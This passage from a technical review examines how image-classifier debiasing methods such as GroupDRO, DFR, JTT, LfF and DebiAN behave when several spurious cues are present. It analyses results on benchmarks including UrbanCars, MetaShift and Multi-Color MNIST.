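Because the attributes overlap, a method that removes a model's reliance on one can appear to remove its reliance on several. Le and colleagues trained GroupDRO with gender labels alone, and its accuracy on blond men was 88.7%, compared with 48.5% for ERM. Accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 86.0% on blond people with beards and from 79.1% to 90.1% on non-blond people with lipstick. Le and colleagues explain such gains by the correlation between the attributes. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the background and the second object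 are independent within a class, so correcting for one does not automatically correct for the other.

Accuracy on older non-blond people, by contrast, fell from 90.9% with ERM to 84.5% with GroupDRO and 81.4% with PRUSC, Le and colleagues' own method. PRUSC uses no group labels and prunes a trained network so that its internal features no longer cluster by attribute. Le and colleagues say that both methods raised worst-group accuracy for every attribute, but in their figures it fell for age, from 88.2% with ERM to 85.7% with GroupDRO and 82.0% with PRUSC.

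The errors are the opposite of what a whac-a-mole effect would produce, although the result resembles one. Blond people in the training set are younger on average, so a model relying on age would classify older people as non-blond too often. GroupDRO instead classified them as blond more often than ERM did. If most older people in CelebA are men, as MultiCelebA's largest groups suggest, the change may have occurred because GroupDRO removed the rule that men are not blond. Accuracies for each combination of gender and age would separate the two explanations.

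*DDB* (2025) notes that long hair and wavy hair are also unevenly distributed between blond and non-blond people in CelebA, and it generates pictures of people with short, straight blond hair to balance them. A grid built on gender alone would not reveal that a model relies on long, wavy hair.

### How MetaShift sorts photographs

MetaShift starts from objects and their surroundings. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, used Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have listed the objects in each picture. The cleaned version has 113,018 images and 1,702 kinds of object. They treated each class, such as cats, separately:

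1. They formed one subset for every tag that occurs with the class, such as "cat with sink" or "cat with fence", and dropped subsets below a minimum size, for example 25 images.
2. They linked subsets that share images, which gives a graph of the contexts in which the class appears.
3. They used the graph to calculate a distance between any two subsets.

MetaShift has 12,868 subsets from 410 classes, about 31 per class, with an average of 200 images each. The tags include objects, 114 object attributes, such as colours, and 37 general contexts, such as "indoor" or "rainy". The subset sizes add up to about 2.6 million images, counting repeats, so an average image belongs to more than 20 subsets. Anyone who builds a benchmark from them therefore has to remove training images that also appear in the test set.

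The strength of a link between subsets $X$ and $Y$ is the number of shared images divided by the size of the smaller subset:

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

Suppose that 100 cat pictures contain a sink, 50 contain a faucet and 40 contain both. The overlap is 40/50, or 0.8. Liang and Zou removed weak links, such as those below 0.1.

To turn links into distances, they gave each subset a position $X_i$ in a space with a few dimensions, choosing the positions that minimise

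$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert X_i - X_j \rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between subsets $i$ and $j$. Strongly linked subsets therefore end up close together. Two constraints keep the positions centred and spread out, since otherwise the best solution would put every subset at the same point. The distance score $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two positions. It can be small even for subsets with no images in common, provided they are linked to the same neighbours.

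### Cats on sofas, dogs on benches

Liang and Zou's first cat-versus-dog task gives each class its own contexts. In the training images, cats always appear with a sofa or a bed. The task has four versions, each with a different pair of contexts for the training dogs, and every version has 400 training images. The test set contains 129 pictures of dogs with a shelf. Liang and Zou compared ERM with IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN, which trains features to be similar across environments.

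| Contexts of the training dogs | Distance to dogs with a shelf | ERM | Best of the other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet, bed | 0.44 | 84.4% | 83.7% (GroupDRO) |
| bag, box | 0.71 | 60.5% | about 62% (IRM, CDANN) |
| bench, bike | 1.12 | 35.7% | 48.1% (CORAL) |
| boat, surfboard | 1.43 | 24.0% | 34.1% (IRM) |

ERM's accuracy falls as the distance grows, as it does in three other tasks with different pairs of classes. The distance is therefore a useful guide within a task, but it is not comparable across tasks, because at a distance of about 1.4 ERM's accuracy was 24.0% on dogs but 70.2% on trucks and 72.9% on horses.

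Distance probably explains only part of the fall. An unfamiliar context alone should push accuracy towards 50%, but when the training dogs were with boats and surfboards, ERM classified 76% of the test dogs as cats. The training cats are by indoor furniture and these training dogs are mostly outdoors, so a shelf is evidence for "cat". In the easiest version, both classes are with household furniture, and beds appear in both, so the surroundings separate the classes much less well. The distance score doesn't measure this difference because it compares dogs only with other dogs.

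The test set also has a serious weakness. It contains only dogs, so a model that always answered "dog" would score 100%. Part of a method's lead over ERM could therefore come from a greater tendency to answer "dog". With 129 images, the sampling error on these accuracies is about 4 points, and choosing the best of four methods inflates the figures in the last column.

The second task resembles Waterbirds. Most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors, and images that break this pattern make up 12%, 6% or 1% of the 1,700 training images. The test set has 576 images, balanced across the four groups. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 71.5%, 70.1% and 56.2% at the three levels, and GroupDRO's was 70.1%, 71.5% and 57.6%. CDANN was the best method at the 1% level, with 62.5%.

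Liang and Zou conclude that the other methods typically beat ERM on worst-group accuracy but that none wins consistently. The lack of a consistent winner is well supported. The evidence for an advantage over ERM is weak for cats and dogs alone, because each test group has about 144 images. That gives a sampling error of about 4 points, and most of the differences are no larger. The evidence is better in a ten-class version with eight more animals, where ERM scored 33.9% at the 1% level, GroupDRO 52.0% and CDANN 56.7%. The ERM baseline is also stronger than usual, since the DomainBed software implicitly oversamples images from small environments.

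In a much larger comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They also found that existing algorithms improve robustness to some kinds of shift but not to others.

### Several tasks called MetaShift

"MetaShift" names the whole collection, so papers that report a result on it may have used different images.

| Version | Training cats | Training dogs | Test | Contexts per class |
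|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Zou, separate contexts | sofa, bed | one of four pairs | dogs with a shelf | two |
| Liang and Zou, indoor/outdoor | mostly indoors | mostly outdoors | balanced | one typical |
| Liang and Zou, from COCO | mostly indoors | mostly outdoors | balanced | one typical |
| Wu and colleagues | sofa, bed | bench, bike | shelf | two |

The third version applies the same procedure to COCO, another annotated collection, with 3,000 training images. At the 1% level, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 45.2%, 11 points lower than on the Visual Genome version. The last version comes from *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) and uses the same training contexts as the third row of Liang and Zou's first task. A score on the indoor/outdoor version is a poor guide to the score on the sofa-and-bench version, because the first measures accuracy on contexts seen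 in training but in new proportions, and the second measures accuracy in a context that neither class had in training.

The versions with two contexts per class resemble the many-to-many challenges in Spawrious. According to the tags, the surroundings identify the class perfectly in training, so there are no conflicting images for a method to reweight. Unlike the locations in Spawrious, the contexts in MetaShift are objects, and one photograph can contain both a sofa and a bed. They could count as two spurious attributes, each present or absent. But the test removes both at once, so its score can't show whether a model that stopped using sofas had come to rely on beds. The indoor/outdoor versions have only one attribute. None of these versions can therefore demonstrate a whac-a-mole effect.

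The photographs also contain cues that nobody selected. Wu and colleagues' method searches for concepts whose influence on a class varies between clusters of the training images, then mixes pictures of those concepts into the other class. In their illustration, it identifies "wrinkle" and "bed" for cats and "bench" and "tree" for dogs. Bed and bench are contexts that define the subsets, while wrinkle and tree happen to appear with them. Wu and colleagues add that if every cat picture contained a bed, no method could determine which concept is spurious.

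### Whether MetaShift contains a spurious correlation

The full MetaShift collection doesn't impose a spurious correlation, as Lynch and colleagues say, but the tasks built from it do. In the indoor/outdoor version, the correlation was deliberately set at roughly 88%, 94% and 99%, just as it was set at 95% in Waterbirds. In the sofa-and-bench version, it is perfect. Liang and Zou say that indoor and outdoor contexts correlate naturally with cats and dogs, so selecting photographs for the indoor/outdoor version strengthens an existing pattern.

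The strengths are less exact than in a composite, because annotators may have missed a sofa or failed to tag a picture as indoors. Liang and Zou argue that such noise makes the tasks more realistic, since few people would collect a set of dog pictures that was entirely indoors. Their argument is reasonable for judging whether a method would be useful, but the noise makes results harder to interpret, because a few untagged sofas among the dogs would be the conflicting images that the design is supposed to exclude.

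A separate experiment gives some evidence that networks use the indoor/outdoor cue. Liang and Zou trained a network on 26 subsets of cats and dogs with 50 images each, and measured how the loss on each evaluation subset changed after every training step. They then used a regression to estimate how much each training subset helped or harmed performance on each evaluation subset. Training on indoor cats raised the loss on indoor dogs, and training on indoor dogs raised the loss on indoor cats, as expected if the network treated "indoors" as a sign of the class. For pictures of dogs with other animals, which are mostly outdoors, training on some indoor dogs helped more than training on outdoor ones, such as dogs with trucks. Liang and Zou suggest that conflicting images may force the network to learn features that carry over to new settings.

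Since every image keeps all its tags, a designer could also use MetaShift to build a task with two separate attributes, such as indoor/outdoor and the presence of a person, but it would be difficult to find enough images with the rare combinations. If two independent cues each matched the class in 95% of 1,700 training images, only about four images would conflict with the class on both cues, and the test set would need many more like them.

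## Methods given labels for only one of the attributes

Someone who annotates training images for one spurious attribute may not know that there is a second. Li and colleagues recreated this situation with UrbanCars. They gave four methods (GroupDRO, SUBG, DFR and domain-independent training, or DI) labels for only the background, only the second object, or both.

### What a missing attribute does to the groups

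Without the object labels, the eight groups of UrbanCars merge into four, one for each combination of car type and background. The two smallest (urban cars on country backgrounds and country cars on urban backgrounds) have 200 images each. In each group, the second object matches the car in 190 images and conflicts with it in 10.

Because the two attributes are independent within a class, the object is equally informative in all four merged groups:

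$$P(\text{object aligned} \mid \text{car type}, \text{background}) = 0.95$$

A classifier that looked only at the object would score 95% in every merged group of the training data. No method that balances these four groups would have a reason to reject it. The four methods balance them in different ways:

- **GroupDRO** gives more weight to images with a misleading background, where the loss is highest, but the object gives the right answer in 95% of those.
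- **SUBG** keeps 200 images from each merged group, or 800 of the original 8,000. The background no longer predicts the car type in this set, but the object is still aligned in about 760 images. Only about 40 images contradict it, compared with 400 in the full training set.
- **DI** has one output layer, or head, for each value of the labelled attribute. The head for urban backgrounds trains only on images with such backgrounds, so the background type cannot help it to tell the cars apart. It will lean towards "urban", because most of its training cars are urban, and the other head will lean towards "country". Adding the two heads' scores at test time roughly cancels these leanings. The object predicts the car type equally well within each head, so nothing cancels its influence.
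- **DFR** refits only the last layer, so it can change how much each of the network's features counts but cannot create new features. Li and colleagues took the balanced data from the training set, using the same subsampling as SUBG. DFR therefore had 800 images with one attribute labelled and 80 with both.

### The UrbanCars results

All the models are ResNet-50s. The figures are averages over six runs, and the paper gives no measure of spread. ERM does not train on the attribute labels, so they affect only its stopping epoch.

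| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | ERM | 97.6% | -15.3 | -11.2 | -69.2 |
| both | GroupDRO | 91.6% | -10.9 | -3.6 | -16.4 |
| both | DI | 89.0% | -2.2 | -1.0 | +0.4 |
| both | SUBG | 71.1% | -4.7 | -0.3 | -6.3 |
| both | DFR | 89.7% | -10.7 | -6.9 | -45.2 |
| background | ERM | 97.8% | -14.6 | -11.3 | -68.5 |
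| background | GroupDRO | 96.0% | -4.2 | -26.9 | -56.5 |
| background | DI | 94.7% | +2.2 | -27.0 | -25.2 |
| background | SUBG | 92.6% | +1.3 | -36.4 | -35.8 |
| background | DFR | 97.4% | -9.8 | -13.6 | -58.9 |
| object | ERM | 97.6% | -15.4 | -11.0 | -68.8 |
| object | GroupDRO | 95.7% | -31.4 | -0.5 | -54.9 |
| object | DI | 94.2% | -36.1 | +2.8 | -35.8 |
| object | SUBG | 93.1% | -60.2 | +2.5 | -62.4 |
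| object | DFR | 97.4% | -19.1 | -8.6 | -64.9 |

Every method given labels for one attribute narrowed the gap for that attribute and widened the gap for the other. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods mitigate the labelled shortcut and amplify the unlabelled one. Most of the changes are far too large to be noise. The exception is DFR with background labels, whose object gap is only 2.3 points wider than ERM's.

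With labels for both attributes, neither single-attribute gap widened for any method, though accuracy sometimes fell. DFR's background gap narrowed from -15.3 to -10.7, but its in-distribution accuracy fell by 7.9 points, so its accuracy on images where only the background misleads fell from 82.3% to 79.0%. SUBG, which had 80 training images, fell to 66.4% on this measure.

All four methods did more damage when the background was the unlabelled attribute. The background covers most of the picture, so it is probably the easier cue to learn. If a developer can label only one of the two attributes, these results suggest labelling the background.

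The methods may perform worse in a real project than in this experiment. Li and colleagues chose the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy over the four merged groups of the validation set, but the object is balanced in that set. A model that relied only on the object would score about 50% on it, but 95% on a validation set distributed like the training data, so a developer using the latter would not notice the problem.

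### Where both cues mislead

Li and colleagues do not mention in their summary that the combined gap narrowed in all eight cases with one attribute labelled. For example, GroupDRO with background labels narrowed it from -68.5 to -56.5. Adding each gap to the in-distribution accuracy shows where the models gained and lost accuracy.

| Labels | Method | Only the labelled attribute conflicts | Only the unlabelled attribute conflicts | Both conflict | Average loss from the unlabelled attribute (points) |
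|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | ERM | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% | 33.4 |
| background | GroupDRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 40.5 |
| background | DI | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 27.9 |
| background | SUBG | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 37.7 |
| background | DFR | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% | 32.0 |
| object | ERM | 86.6% | 82.2% | 28.8% | 37.4 |
| object | GroupDRO | 95.2% | 64.3% | 40.8% | 43.8 |
| object | DI | 97.0% | 58.1% | 58.4% | 38.3 |
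| object | SUBG | 95.6% | 32.9% | 30.7% | 64.2 |
| object | DFR | 88.8% | 78.3% | 32.5% | 38.5 |

DI with background labels lost 19 points on images where only the object misleads but gained 40 where both the object and the background do. The method therefore looks like a success by worst-group accuracy alone but a failure by the object gap alone.

With background labels, GroupDRO averages about 74.6% over the four cells of the aligned/conflicting grid, the same as ERM and less than DI, which averages about 82.6%. On a balanced test set, GroupDRO would therefore have made about as many errors as ERM, but distributed differently across the cells.

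The last column of the table measures how much accuracy falls when the unlabelled attribute changes from aligned to conflicting, averaged over images whose labelled attribute is aligned and images where it conflicts. Differences of two or three points in this column mean little. By this measure, dependence on the unlabelled attribute rose by 6 to 7 points for GroupDRO and by 27 points for SUBG with object labels. It stayed close to ERM's for DFR and for DI with object labels, and fell for DI with background labels. A wider gap can therefore appear without greater overall dependence on the cue, as with JTT on UrbanCars.

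The grid also shows that GroupDRO did not fully remove the labelled shortcut, the background. When the object is already misleading, a misleading background lowers GroupDRO's accuracy from 69.1% to 39.5%, even though its background gap is only -4.2. In the same case, the background makes almost no difference to the accuracy of DI and SUBG.

The results could differ in datasets such as CelebA, where the attributes overlap.

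### Why DFR did better in 2026

Alavi reran GroupDRO and DFR with labels for both attributes on a rebuilt copy of UrbanCars, again with a ResNet-50. Alavi also ran IRM, using each combination of background and object as a training environment. The figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy |
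|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | -8.3 | -10.1 | -61.4 | 20.0% ± 1.3 |
| IRM | 95.4% | -10.9 | -6.1 | -26.5 | 66.7% ± 6.4 |
| GroupDRO | 95.0% | -6.8 | -4.3 | -10.7 | 80.5% ± 1.6 |
| DFR | 94.2% | -4.8 | -3.4 | -3.6 | 86.9% ± 1.0 |

GroupDRO and DFR were less sensitive than ERM to both cues. Swapping the background changed 22.9% of ERM's predictions, 8.6% of GroupDRO's and 6.8% of DFR's. Swapping the second object changed 18.0%, 5.4% and 3.4%, respectively. IRM's background gap was slightly wider than ERM's, but it varied by 4.1 points between runs.

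DFR went from a poor result in 2023 to the best of these four. Its accuracy on images where both cues mislead was 44.5% in the first experiment and 90.6% in the second. Some of the gain probably comes from the new copy of the dataset or the training schedule, since ERM and GroupDRO also improved, though by only about 9 points each.

The rest of the difference is probably due to the data used to refit the last layer. Li and colleagues used 80 images that the network had already been trained on. If the network already classified most of these correctly, refitting had few errors to correct. Alavi used the validation set, which has 125 images in each of the eight groups, none of them seen in training, and averaged the last layer's weights over 20 balanced subsets. Kim and colleagues also had to refit DFR's last layer on training images, which is consistent with their weak result for DFR on MultiCelebA.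 A direct test would run both versions of DFR on the same trained network.

The balance of the validation set may matter more than its group labels. Even a random sample from this set would largely remove the correlation between the cues and the car type. ShortcutProbe, which refits the last layer using validation images and their class labels but no group labels, reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy in the same rerun. It also uses an extra training objective, so it differs from DFR in more than the use of group labels, but its result suggests that much of the gain comes from access to balanced data.

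Such data would be hard to get outside a benchmark. If images with two misleading cues were as rare as they are in the UrbanCars training data, a developer would have to look through about 100,000 images to find as many of them as the validation set contains.

Alavi did not repeat the experiments with one attribute labelled, so the rerun does not test the 2023 results on missing labels. DFR might have done well using this validation set with only background labels, because balancing the backgrounds would leave the objects balanced too.

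### Labelling more attributes

If missing labels are the problem, one answer is to label every attribute. Shrestha and colleagues tested how far this goes on Biased MNIST, with its seven cues of strength 0.7. They trained a small convolutional network with five methods that use attribute labels. Besides GroupDRO, IRM and upweighting, these were:

- RUBi, which trains a second classifier to predict the digit from the attribute labels alone and gives more weight to images that this classifier gets wrong.
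- LNL ("Learning Not to Learn"), which penalises features from which a second network can predict the attribute.

They first labelled one attribute at a time. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, where ERM scored 42.0%.

| Method | Average over the seven attributes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 27.2% | 22.6% (digit colour) | 32.8% |
| Upweighting | 30.1% | 19.4% (digit colour) | 40.9% (distractor colour) |
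| IRM | 38.7% | 37.5% (texture type) | 40.9% (digit colour) |
| RUBi | 38.9% | 24.0% (digit colour) | 49.5% (distractor colour) |
| LNL | 40.6% | 34.3% (texture colour) | 44.1% (distractor shape) |

Shrestha and colleagues' statement that all of these methods did worse than ERM is true of the averages but not of every result. RUBi beat ERM for four of the seven choices of labelled attribute, and LNL did so for two.

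Most of the methods could reduce dependence on the labelled cue. With labels for background colour, upweighting cut the accuracy difference between aligned and conflicting backgrounds from 31.2 points to 3.1. The difference grew by 1 to 6 points for five of the six unlabelled cues, which is the same pattern as on UrbanCars but much weaker. With seven cues, the labelled one is a smaller part of what the network relies on, so losing it probably increases reliance on the others less.

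The low overall accuracies are harder to explain. With position labels, upweighting scored 21.4% and GroupDRO 26.8%, even though ERM barely used the digit's position and correcting for it should have made little difference. Poor tuning may be part of the reason, because the researchers chose the settings in a single run with distractor shape as the labelled attribute and reused them for the other attributes. They also found that a low learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters, the usual remedy for GroupDRO and upweighting, did not help on this dataset.

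Like GroupDRO, RUBi and IRM got worse as labels for more attributes were added. Upweighting did not show the same decline, but it stayed below ERM.

Complete labels were probably of so little use because they split the training set into very small groups. If the training set has MNIST's 60,000 images and the program draws the cues independently, then with two attributes labelled, a group that conflicts on both has about seven images on average. With three labelled, a group that conflicts on all three averages 0.2 images, so most such groups are empty. With all seven labelled, about 35% of the training images conflict on at least three attributes, and nearly all of these are the only member of their group. GroupDRO's largest group loss is then often the loss on a single image, which may be high just because the digit is badly written.

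Two methods in the comparison use no attribute labels in training. Learning from Failure (LfF) scored 56.6%, the best result, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, scored 41.3%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that methods relying on attribute labels cannot handle several sources of bias, and they recommend research on methods that do not use them. The UrbanCars results show that this conclusion is too broad, because with eight groups and labels for both attributes, GroupDRO and DI clearly improved on ERM where both cues are misleading. The conclusion is better supported for datasets with thousands of groups.

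Even four binary attributes cause serious trouble. In Alavi's cat-and-dog test, where the worst groups are nearly empty, GroupDRO reached 34.4% and DFR 43.6%, about half or less of what they reached on UrbanCars. UrbanCars has 10 images per class that conflict on both of its cues. To have as many that conflict on all four cues, a designer would need 1.6 million images per class.

DFR was also at a disadvantage in this test because Alavi trained the network from scratch, whereas the UrbanCars network started from ImageNet weights and already had features for recognising objects. Alavi got a worst-group accuracy of 19.0% by refitting only the last layer of the cat-and-dog network on images with randomised cues, and about 71% by training the whole network on such images. The frozen features apparently contained too little information about the animals for any new last layer to work well.

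## Methods that infer the attribute or alter the images

Methods that work without attribute labels are mainly of two kinds. Some infer from a model's behaviour which training images conflict with a shortcut, and use that guess in place of a label. Others alter the images, or constrain the network in some general way, to make shortcuts less useful. Both kinds look attractive when a dataset has several shortcuts, because nobody has to annotate them all.

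### Four ways to guess which images conflict

Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side, the first of which is meant to learn the shortcut. If $p$ is the probability that the first network gives to an image's correct class, its loss scales that image's contribution by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, an image with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.93 and one with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.20. The first network therefore learns mostly from images that are already easy for it, and comes to rely on whatever cue makes them easy. The second network, which the developer keeps, is trained with more weight on images where the first network's loss is high relative to the second network's.

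Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ERM reference model for only a few epochs (passes through the training data). It then assumes that every image this model misclassifies is conflicting. On UrbanCars, each misclassified image appeared 100 times in the final model's training data.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts from a briefly trained ERM model, which it then freezes. It divides the training images into two artificial environments, choosing the division that makes the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as large as possible. For an environment $e$ with average loss $R_e$ and a model with output scores $f$, the penalty is

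$$\left(\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w f)\right|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

EIIL's penalty is large when multiplying the reference model's scores by a number $w$ slightly different from 1 would change the loss a lot. If the reference model follows the background, larger scores would lower the loss on images with aligned backgrounds and raise it on images with conflicting ones. These effects cancel when the two kinds of image are mixed, so the penalty is largest when they are in separate environments. EIIL then passes the environments to a method that needs group labels, such as GroupDRO or IRM.

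DebiAN has no fixed reference model. It alternates between training a classifier and training a second network, the discoverer, which looks for a pattern in the classifier's current predictions. Among images of one class, let $p_i$ be the classifier's probability for the correct class of image $i$, and $d_i$ the discoverer's probability that the image belongs to the first of two groups. The average $p_i$ in each group is

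$$\bar{P}_1 = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,p_i}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad \bar{P}_0 = \frac{\sum_i (1-d_i)\,p_i}{\sum_i (1-d_i)}$$

and the discoverer minimises

$$-\log\left|\bar{P}_1 - \bar{P}_0\right| \;-\; \log\left(1 - \left|\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (2d_i - 1)\right|\right)$$

The first term rewards separating images the classifier handles well from those it handles badly. The second penalises unequal groups, because otherwise the discoverer could put every image in one group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty has a drawback, because conflicting images are rare and a correct split is therefore unequal. Correctly splitting UrbanCars by background would put 5% of the images in one group and incur a penalty of 2.3, while an even split would incur none.

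The classifier then minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 + w_i)\log p_i$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that image $i$ belongs to the group with the lower average. An image's weight can therefore at most double.

All four methods sort the images into two kinds or score them along one scale. LfF, JTT and EIIL assume that a network learns the shortcut early, so the images that an early model fits poorly are the ones that conflict with the shortcut. This worked for JTT on Waterbirds, which has one planned shortcut. If there are two, the early errors may reflect only one of them, and the method may fail to distinguish images that conflict with the other from aligned images. DebiAN can respond to cues that the classifier learns later, but it makes only one split at a time.

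### Two colours of unequal strength

Li and colleagues tested this assumption on Multi-Color MNIST, with a strength of 0.99 for the left colour and 0.95 for the right. They compared ERM and DebiAN with LfF, EIIL and PGI. PGI is a variant of EIIL in which a small network predicts the groups from the classifier's features. The figures are means over three runs.

| Left colour | Right colour | ERM | LfF | EIIL | PGI | DebiAN |
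|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 82.6% | 95.6% |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 26.6% | 76.5% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| Average of the four | | 57.4% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 54.3% | 72.0% |

LfF shows a clear whac-a-mole effect. Its first network separated aligned from conflicting left colours with 100% accuracy throughout training, but did no better than chance (50%) on the right colour. LfF therefore trained the second network with extra weight on the images whose left colour conflicts with the digit, about 600 of the 60,000. If the program draws the colours independently, the right colour still indicates the correct digit in about 570 of these. The second network learned the right colour instead of the digit.

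The same reversal occurred when the left colour's strength was 0.98 or 0.995. When both strengths were 0.95, the colour that LfF detected depended on the random seed. In two of three runs, its first network mainly detected the right colour at first, then gradually detected both. In the third, it mainly detected the left. LfF's mean accuracy over the three runs was 71.1% where only the right colour conflicted and 69.8% where only the left did, with standard deviations of 33.7 and 25.9 points. Averaging over runs can hide a whac-a-mole effect that changes direction from one run to the next.

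EIIL and DebiAN did much better, raising accuracy by 43 and 49 points on images where only the left colour conflicts and losing almost none where only the right one does. At the end of the first epoch, DebiAN's discoverer distinguished aligned from conflicting images with 60 to 70% accuracy for both colours. Its accuracy then fell towards 50% as the classifier relied less on colour. PGI's inferred groups matched neither colour better than chance, which fits its failure to improve on ERM.

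EIIL and DebiAN have high averages, but these do not show that the network learned to read digits reliably. When the two colours point to different digits, a classifier that uses only colour has to pick one, so its accuracies in the two middle rows can add up to about 100% at most. LfF's add up to 103%, ERM's to 125% and DebiAN's to 172%, so DebiAN's classifier must use the digit's shape to choose between the two colours. But when both colours point to the wrong digit, it is right only 16.0% of the time, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

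DebiAN's lead over EIIL is also modest, and Li and colleagues designed both DebiAN and the dataset. However, they used hyperparameters that LfF's developers had used for single-colour MNIST, so they did not tune them in DebiAN's favour.

DebiAN also reportedly mitigates two biases in a network that classifies gender in CelebA photographs. Over groups defined by gender and lipstick, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.9% with ERM to 61.7% with DebiAN, and it also improved for heavy makeup. These results are weak evidence that DebiAN corrected two biases separately, because people with heavy makeup probably also tend to wear lipstick.

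### One epoch decides which cue gets worse

UrbanCars gives both cues, the background and the second object, a strength of 0.95, but networks learn them at different rates. Li and colleagues measured how often an ERM model's predictions on the balanced validation set matched the labels for the background, the second object and the car, where 50% agreement means no relationship. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images, the second object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. After two epochs, agreement was about 71% for both the background and the second object, and 63.4% for the car.

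They then ran JTT and EIIL with reference models from each of these epochs, along with LfF and DebiAN. The last column below is the sum of the in-distribution accuracy and the combined gap.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy where both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | -15.3 | -11.2 | -69.2 | 28.4% |
| LfF | 97.2% | -11.6 | -18.4 | -63.2 | 34.0% |
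| JTT, one-epoch reference | 95.9% | -8.1 | -13.3 | -40.1 | 55.8% |
| EIIL, one-epoch reference | 95.5% | -4.2 | -24.7 | -44.9 | 50.6% |
| JTT, two-epoch reference | 94.6% | -23.3 | -5.3 | -52.1 | 42.5% |
| EIIL, two-epoch reference | 95.5% | -21.5 | -6.8 | -49.6 | 45.9% |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | -14.9 | -10.5 | -69.0 | 29.0% |

JTT and EIIL narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap when the reference model was trained for one epoch, and did the opposite when it was trained for two. One extra epoch reversed which cue did more damage, even though final training ran for up to 300 epochs. Without labels for both cues, a developer would have no obvious way to choose between the two reference models.

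The one-epoch result is easy to explain because the reference model mostly followed the background. Its errors were mostly images with misleading backgrounds, and the object was aligned in 95% of those. The two-epoch result is harder to explain. Li and colleagues argue that the reference model had become better at revealing the object shortcut, but its predictions agreed with the background just as often, so its errors should have marked both cues about equally. Agreement on the validation set may be too coarse to predict which training images the model gets wrong.

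EIIL widened the object gap by 13.5 points with one epoch and the background gap by 6.2 points with two epochs. JTT's two-epoch model widened the background gap by 8.0 points, and LfF widened the object gap by 7.2 points. These changes are well above the sampling error of about 2 points on each accuracy. JTT's one-epoch model widened the object gap by only 2.1 points, which could be noise.

Using a much later reference model does not solve the problem. On UrbanCars, reference models from epochs 40, 50 and 60, the epochs JTT's developers had tried on Waterbirds, each left all three gaps within about 1.5 points of ERM's. By then the network has presumably fitted almost all the training images, so JTT has few misclassified images to repeat in training.

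DebiAN widened neither single-attribute gap, but only because it hardly changed anything. The cap on its weights may partly explain this. Even if the discoverer found every image with a misleading background, doubling their weight would raise their share of the total from 5% to only about 9.5%. Doubling the weight can have a larger effect on Multi-Color MNIST, where ERM's dependence on the left colour falls steeply as counterexamples become more common.

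Li and colleagues added a second biased network to LfF so that it might find a second shortcut, and called the method Learning from Multiple Failures (LfMF). On UrbanCars its gaps were -15.6 for the background, -12.7 for the object and -71.2 for both. These are within 2 points of ERM's gaps, so although Li and colleagues count them as amplification of both shortcuts, it is safer to conclude that LfMF had no useful effect. Two networks that both favour easy images may well learn the same cue unless something in the training makes them differ.

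### Changing the images instead of the weights

Image augmentation alters training pictures at random, usually to improve ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues tested four general methods of this kind, one penalty on the network's outputs, and one method that edits the image with knowledge of where the car is:

- Mixup blends two whole images and their labels.
- CutMix cuts a rectangle from one image, pastes it into another, and mixes the labels in proportion to area.
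- Cutout blanks out a random part of the image.
- AugMix combines several distorted versions of an image.
- Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores and leaves the images alone.
- CF+F augmentation makes two edited versions of an image. In one, a grey box covers the car. In the other, random noise replaces everything outside the box around the car.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy where both conflict |
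|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | -15.3 | -11.2 | -69.2 | 28.4% |
| Mixup | 98.3% | -12.6 | -9.3 | -61.8 | 36.5% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | -45.0 | -4.8 | -86.5 | 10.1% |
| Cutout | 97.8% | -15.8 | -10.4 | -71.4 | 26.4% |
| AugMix | 98.2% | -10.3 | -12.1 | -70.2 | 28.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | -15.0 | -3.6 | -36.1 | 61.2% |
| CF+F | 96.8% | -16.0 | +0.4 | -19.4 | 77.4% |

CutMix did by far the most harm. When only the background was misleading, its accuracy was 51.6%, about chance, compared with 82.3% for ERM. Li and colleagues attribute this to how it mixes labels. A pasted rectangle that covers 30% of the image contributes 30% of the label, whatever it shows, so the network learns to weigh evidence by area, and the background covers more than two thirds of an UrbanCars image. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 73.9% to 47.4%. This makes the explanation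 more convincing, but nobody has tested it directly, for example by running CutMix without the area rule.

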